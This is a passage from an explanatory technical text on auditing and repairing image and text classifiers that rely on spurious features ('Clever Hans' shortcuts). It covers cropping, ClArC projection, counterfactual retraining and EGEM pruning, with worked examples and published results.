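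A valid proof also doesn't show that the model is fair or that LIME describes it well. Researchers have built models that make harmful decisions but have harmless-looking explanations, and Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't prevent this. The bank could also try many settings before it makes the commitment and keep the ones that make its refusals look best. A regulator could prevent that by choosing the settings, but an auditor would still have to test the model's decisions directly.

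## Correcting a fault without retraining

An inspector's options for dealing with a confirmed fault depend on how much control she has over the model. An outside auditor can report it, preferably with pairs of inputs that let others reproduce the result. A buyer can stop using the model, restrict its inputs, have a person review the affected cases, or press the vendor for a corrected version.

The hospital with the knee network could crop the tag out of every X-ray before feeding the X-rays to the network, which requires no access to the weights. Cropping also worked for the melanoma product that reacted to surgical ink. But a network that has relied on the tag to detect arthritis may miss more patients without it. Suppose 70 of 100 arthritic knees have a tag, and the network detects all 70 of those but only 20 of the other 30, or 90% overall. If the tagged knees are otherwise no easier to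 diagnose, it will detect only about 67% after cropping. The hospital has to measure the accuracy again on cropped images, and may find that the network never learned enough about joints to be useful.

Human review works if staff can tell which cases need it. They can easily pick out X-rays with a tag, but not X-rays that are slightly too dark.

A team that has the weights can also edit the network. Editing matters most when the fault comes from a model that many other systems use.

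### Faults inherited from a shared model

Many developers start from a foundation model, a large pretrained model that turns each image into a list of numbers called a representation. They then train a small classifier on the representations. If the foundation model represents images by the wrong features, every classifier built on it can inherit the fault.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for such faults in models that had learned without task labels, in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024; journal version, *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, 2025). In one experiment they trained a COVID-19 classifier on representations from PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP further trained on radiology images and their captions. As in DeGrave's study, many of the negative X-rays came from the NIH and all the positive ones came from a public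 collection on GitHub, but this time the GitHub collection also supplied some negatives.

The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly but wrongly labeled 40% of the negative images from GitHub as COVID-19. The test set had only 25 such images, so 40% is about ten mistakes.

To find the cause, Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP, an extension of LRP that explains why a model treats two images as similar. The similarity of images x and x′ is

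y = Σ_k Φ_k(x) × Φ_k(x′)

where Φ_k is the k-th number in the representation. BiLRP makes an LRP map of each number for both images, multiplies the relevance of every patch in one image by that of every patch in the other, and adds up the results. The highest scores show which pairs of patches make the images similar. For pairs of COVID-19 X-rays, these patches contained written annotations. The method needed no information about where the images came from.

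General-purpose models had similar faults. CLIP matched pictures of garbage trucks by a logo in the corner. Two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, matched pictures of fish by the people holding them. When the researchers kept only fish pictures that included people and balanced the classes, the score of a classifier built on Barlow Twins fell from 83.1% to 75.6%. An ordinary supervised network's score fell from 86.2% to 84.2%, so the selected pictures were probably somewhat harder, but not by enough to explain the larger drop for Barlow Twins.

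The researchers also tested detectors that look for manufacturing defects by comparing a product with pictures of defect-free ones. One detector, D2Neighbors, relied partly on fine pixel noise. When they switched to better image-resizing software, which smooths out such noise, the share of defects D2Neighbors missed rose from 4% to 26%. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already found Clever Hans behaviour in every detector it examined.

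Kauffmann and colleagues then edited the models. In an early layer of CLIP, they removed the feature maps (grids of activations, each produced by one learned filter) that responded most to text. For the defect detectors, they blurred the input. The table gives accuracy for CLIP and the F1 score for the detectors, which combines the share of defects found with the share of alarms that are correct:

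| Model | Original conditions | Changed conditions | Repaired, original conditions | Repaired, changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with a logo added to every truck | 85.0% | 80.5% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| D2Neighbors, with new resizing software | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore, with new resizing software | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

These repairs took little compute and did not reduce accuracy on the tasks tested. But a team that uses CLIP to read street signs would not want a version that ignores text. The researchers also did not report a repair of PubMedCLIP.

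One argument for correcting the shared model is that otherwise every team has to repeat the repair for each new task. The model's owner may take a long time to correct it, since retraining is expensive and new releases are infrequent. Until then, a team that has downloaded the weights can edit its own copy, but a hospital that bought a finished product has to ask its vendor to make the correction.

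### Suppressing a known artefact

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, introduced Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) for faults that someone has already identified. Its projective version doesn't change the network's weights:

1. Collect images of one class with the artefact and images of the same class without it. The researchers found such groups with SpRAy, the method that clusters relevance maps.
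2. Run both groups through the network and record the activations at a chosen layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups. Its weights, scaled to length 1, give a direction v that stands for the artefact, as in TCAV.
4. Calculate z, the average activation of the images without the artefact.
5. Insert a new layer that replaces each activation a with

h(a) = a − [v · (a − z)] v

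The new layer sets the amount of the artefact to its average in clean images and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged.

Suppose a layer of the knee network has one unit for the tag and one for joint narrowing, and the arthritis score is their sum. Clean X-rays have average activations of (0, 2), and v is (1, 0), which points along the tag unit only. For a tagged X-ray of a healthy knee, the correction changes the activations from (5, 1) to (0, 1), so the score falls from 6 to 1. An untagged X-ray of an arthritic knee, with activations (0, 4), keeps its score of 4.

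If the tagged X-rays in step 1 also showed more narrowing than the others, v might be (0.8, 0.6). The healthy knee's score would still fall, to 1.24, so the repair would look successful. But the arthritic knee's score would also fall, from 4 to 2.32, even though its X-ray never had a tag.

Anders and colleagues applied this version to a network that classifies skin lesions. Colourful plasters appeared only beside harmless moles in its training data, so a plaster could lead the network to classify a cancer as harmless. Adding the plaster's direction to the activations of every image lowered the average probability of the correct class from 0.97 to 0.11, and the repair raised that probability to about 0.96. This test was easy to pass because the repair removes the same direction the researchers had added. They therefore also looked at relevance maps of real images with plasters, which showed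 less relevance on the plasters and more on the moles after the repair.

Early layers usually worked best for artefacts that were simple marks in a fixed place, while later layers worked best for objects that vary in position and appearance. An engineer should therefore try several layers.

Projection can leave accuracy almost unchanged. On ordinary photographs, it barely changed the average class scores for the two artefacts the researchers measured most closely. But it applies to every class, and a feature that is spurious for one may be legitimate for another. For example, a network that detects both collapsed lungs and chest drains can't ignore drains altogether.

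The augmentative version of ClArC adds the artefact to images or activations of other classes, so that it no longer distinguishes one class from another, and then trains the later layers further. The network may then learn better features, but the method requires training data and computing power. Anders and colleagues found no visible loss of accuracy on ordinary images. However, *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) reports tests in which this version reduced reliance on the spurious feature but lowered accuracy on images both with and without that feature.

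### How well the repairs work on scarce data

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared several repairs on nine faulty networks. Most of the networks had learned from only 800 images, with as few as eight in the rarest group, such as smiling people with a faint watermark. The researchers divided the test images into four groups by class and spurious feature, and averaged the accuracy over the groups. This table shows five of the nine networks:

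| Task and spurious feature | Before repair | Retrained last layer | Projection | Counterfactual images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | 51.1% | 52.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling; strength of a watermark | 51.3% | 57.5% | 65.9% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair; gender | 72.7% | 73.1% | 74.4% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue; colour cast from the hospital | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.1% | 78.7% |
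| Maturity of ovarian follicles; their size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 76.6% | 83.9% |

Projection improved all nine networks, but Delzer and Bender also trained the later layers after inserting it. Their results don't show what projection would achieve without retraining.

Retraining only the last layer on balanced data is quick, but in most cases there were just 32 images to retrain on. The network had usually memorised those images already, so it had little left to learn from them. Retraining worked much better on the follicles, where there were 372 images. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) also leaves the network's features unchanged, but retrains how it weights different regions of the image.

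The most effective method overall uses a generator to edit each image until the network's prediction changes. An expert then judges whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, the developer adds the edited image to the training data under its original label, then retrains the last layer. In the experiment, a second network trained on unbiased data replaced the expert. For most of the tasks, a person would have had to judge about 4,000 edited images. On another version of the tissue task, the method lowered accuracy in the worst group from 42.1% to 36.2%.

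Projection and last-layer retraining both need to know which images contain the spurious feature. Delzer and Bender tried to get these labels from SpRAy but found no usable ones for four of the nine networks. In one small group, only 20% of the labels were correct. Someone who can see the feature, as the engineer can see the tag, may do better to label a few hundred images by hand.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a way to find the direction without labels. It compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning,

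ΔW = W_after − W_before

and extracts the main directions of the change. A person then decides whether any of them represents a spurious feature. This could suit a team that fine-tuned a public model and kept the original weights. The mathematical guarantee depends on several assumptions, however, and doesn't apply when the spurious feature is one that naturally accompanies the task.

### Weakening whatever clean data do not use

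Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, consider a user who doesn't know what the artefact is. She has someone else's model and a small set of her own images, and both the predictions and the explanations look right. She may not see the fault because none of her images contain the artefact.

Their method, explanation-guided exposure minimisation, keeps what her images use and weakens the rest. For a connection with weight w from neuron i to neuron j, a simple form of the objective is to minimise the average over her images of

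(a_i w d_j − a_i w_old d_j)² + λ (w d_j)²

where a_i is the activation of neuron i, d_j is how strongly neuron j affects the output, and w_old is the original weight. The first term keeps the explanations close to the originals. The second penalises sensitivity to neuron i, whether or not her images activate it. If a_i and d_j are independent, the best solution is to multiply each neuron's activation by

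c_i = mean(a_i²) / (mean(a_i²) + λ)

Suppose λ is 1. A neuron for joint narrowing has a mean squared activation of 9 on her X-rays, so it keeps 90% of its strength. A neuron for the tag has a mean of 0.01 because none of her X-rays have tags, so it keeps about 1%. A tag on a later X-ray then has almost no effect.

A single neuron often responds to both useful and spurious features. A second version of the method, PCA-EGEM, therefore uses principal component analysis to find the main directions in which activations vary across the user's images. It applies the same formula to those directions instead of to single neurons.

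The user must also choose λ. She can't measure the benefit without examples of the artefact, so Linhardt and colleagues recommend the strongest setting that keeps accuracy on her own images within 1% to 5% of the original. They used 5% in their experiments. The method requires the weights and some correctly classified images from each class, but not the original training data or labels for the artefact.

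They tested it on a film-review classifier that had learned to treat the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion." as a sign of a positive review. They repaired it with 2,000 reviews without looking for the sentence:

| | Original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reviews | 92.4% | 90.1% |
| The same reviews with the sentence added | 50.0% | 88.8% |

The repair cost 2.3 percentage points on ordinary reviews and gained 38.8 when the sentence was present.

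The results for images were more mixed. With 700 clean images per class, PCA-EGEM raised a skin-lesion network's accuracy on images with plasters by more than ten percentage points without lowering it on clean images. Fine-tuning the whole network on the same clean images hardly helped with the plasters, so leaving an artefact out of new training data isn't enough to stop a network from relying on it. But no method improved a network that associated grey borders with mountain bikes. Smaller samples often still protected against the artefact but tended to reduce accuracy more, because they did not activate all the useful features.

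The method can also preserve a fault. If the engineer's own X-rays come from the original hospital and have tags, the tag neuron will be active and survive the pruning. She should therefore use X-rays from several places and leave out any feature she already suspects.

### When a repair fails

A repair can remove useful features along with the spurious one. Anders and colleagues tried to stop a gender classifier from treating shirt collars as a sign that someone is male. Men with collars in the sample images often had uncovered ears, and the repair also reduced the relevance of ears. The repair overcorrected as well. After the researchers added the collar's direction and applied the repair, the average probability of "female" was 0.60, compared with 0.49 in the original network.

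Linhardt and colleagues saw a related problem with a network that detects blond hair. After their repair, it detected more blond men but fewer blond people in hats or blurry photographs, where the hair is hard to see and the network had relied on weaker clues. The engineer should therefore compare accuracy on X-rays without tags before and after the repair, separately for different kinds of patient. Mild arthritis deserves particular attention because the evidence in the joint is faint.

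The repaired network may also rely on another spurious feature. Further training can teach it a new one, especially if the set of images is small. Projection without training can't do that, but a feature that used to be secondary may now determine more of the network's predictions. When Delzer and Bender searched for a hospital's colour cast, SpRAy instead grouped some images by a black bar that happened to appear in only one class. The engineer should repeat her search on the repaired network and test it at another hospital.

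A relevance map can improve without a matching change in behaviour. Anders and colleagues cite research showing that someone can manipulate a model's attribution maps while leaving its predictions the same. The engineer can check for this by repeating the original intervention test:

remaining effect = effect of the tag after repair / effect before repair

If the tag used to raise the probability of arthritis by 0.33 and now raises it by 0.03, about 9% of the effect remains. She should measure this by pasting real tags onto X-rays she did not use for the repair. Adding the direction v to the activations would only test whether the new layer removes v. She should also test every class, because in the gender classifier the repair reduced the relevance of collars in pictures of men but sometimes increased it in pictures of women.

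These checks need enough images. In most of Delzer and Bender's datasets, the rarest groups had two validation images each, so a group's accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. That made it hard to choose the best version of a repair.

When a vendor supplies the repaired model, an auditor should run the tests herself on images the vendor has not seen. A vendor that has the image pairs from her report could adjust the model until it passes on them, even if the tag still affects its output on other images.
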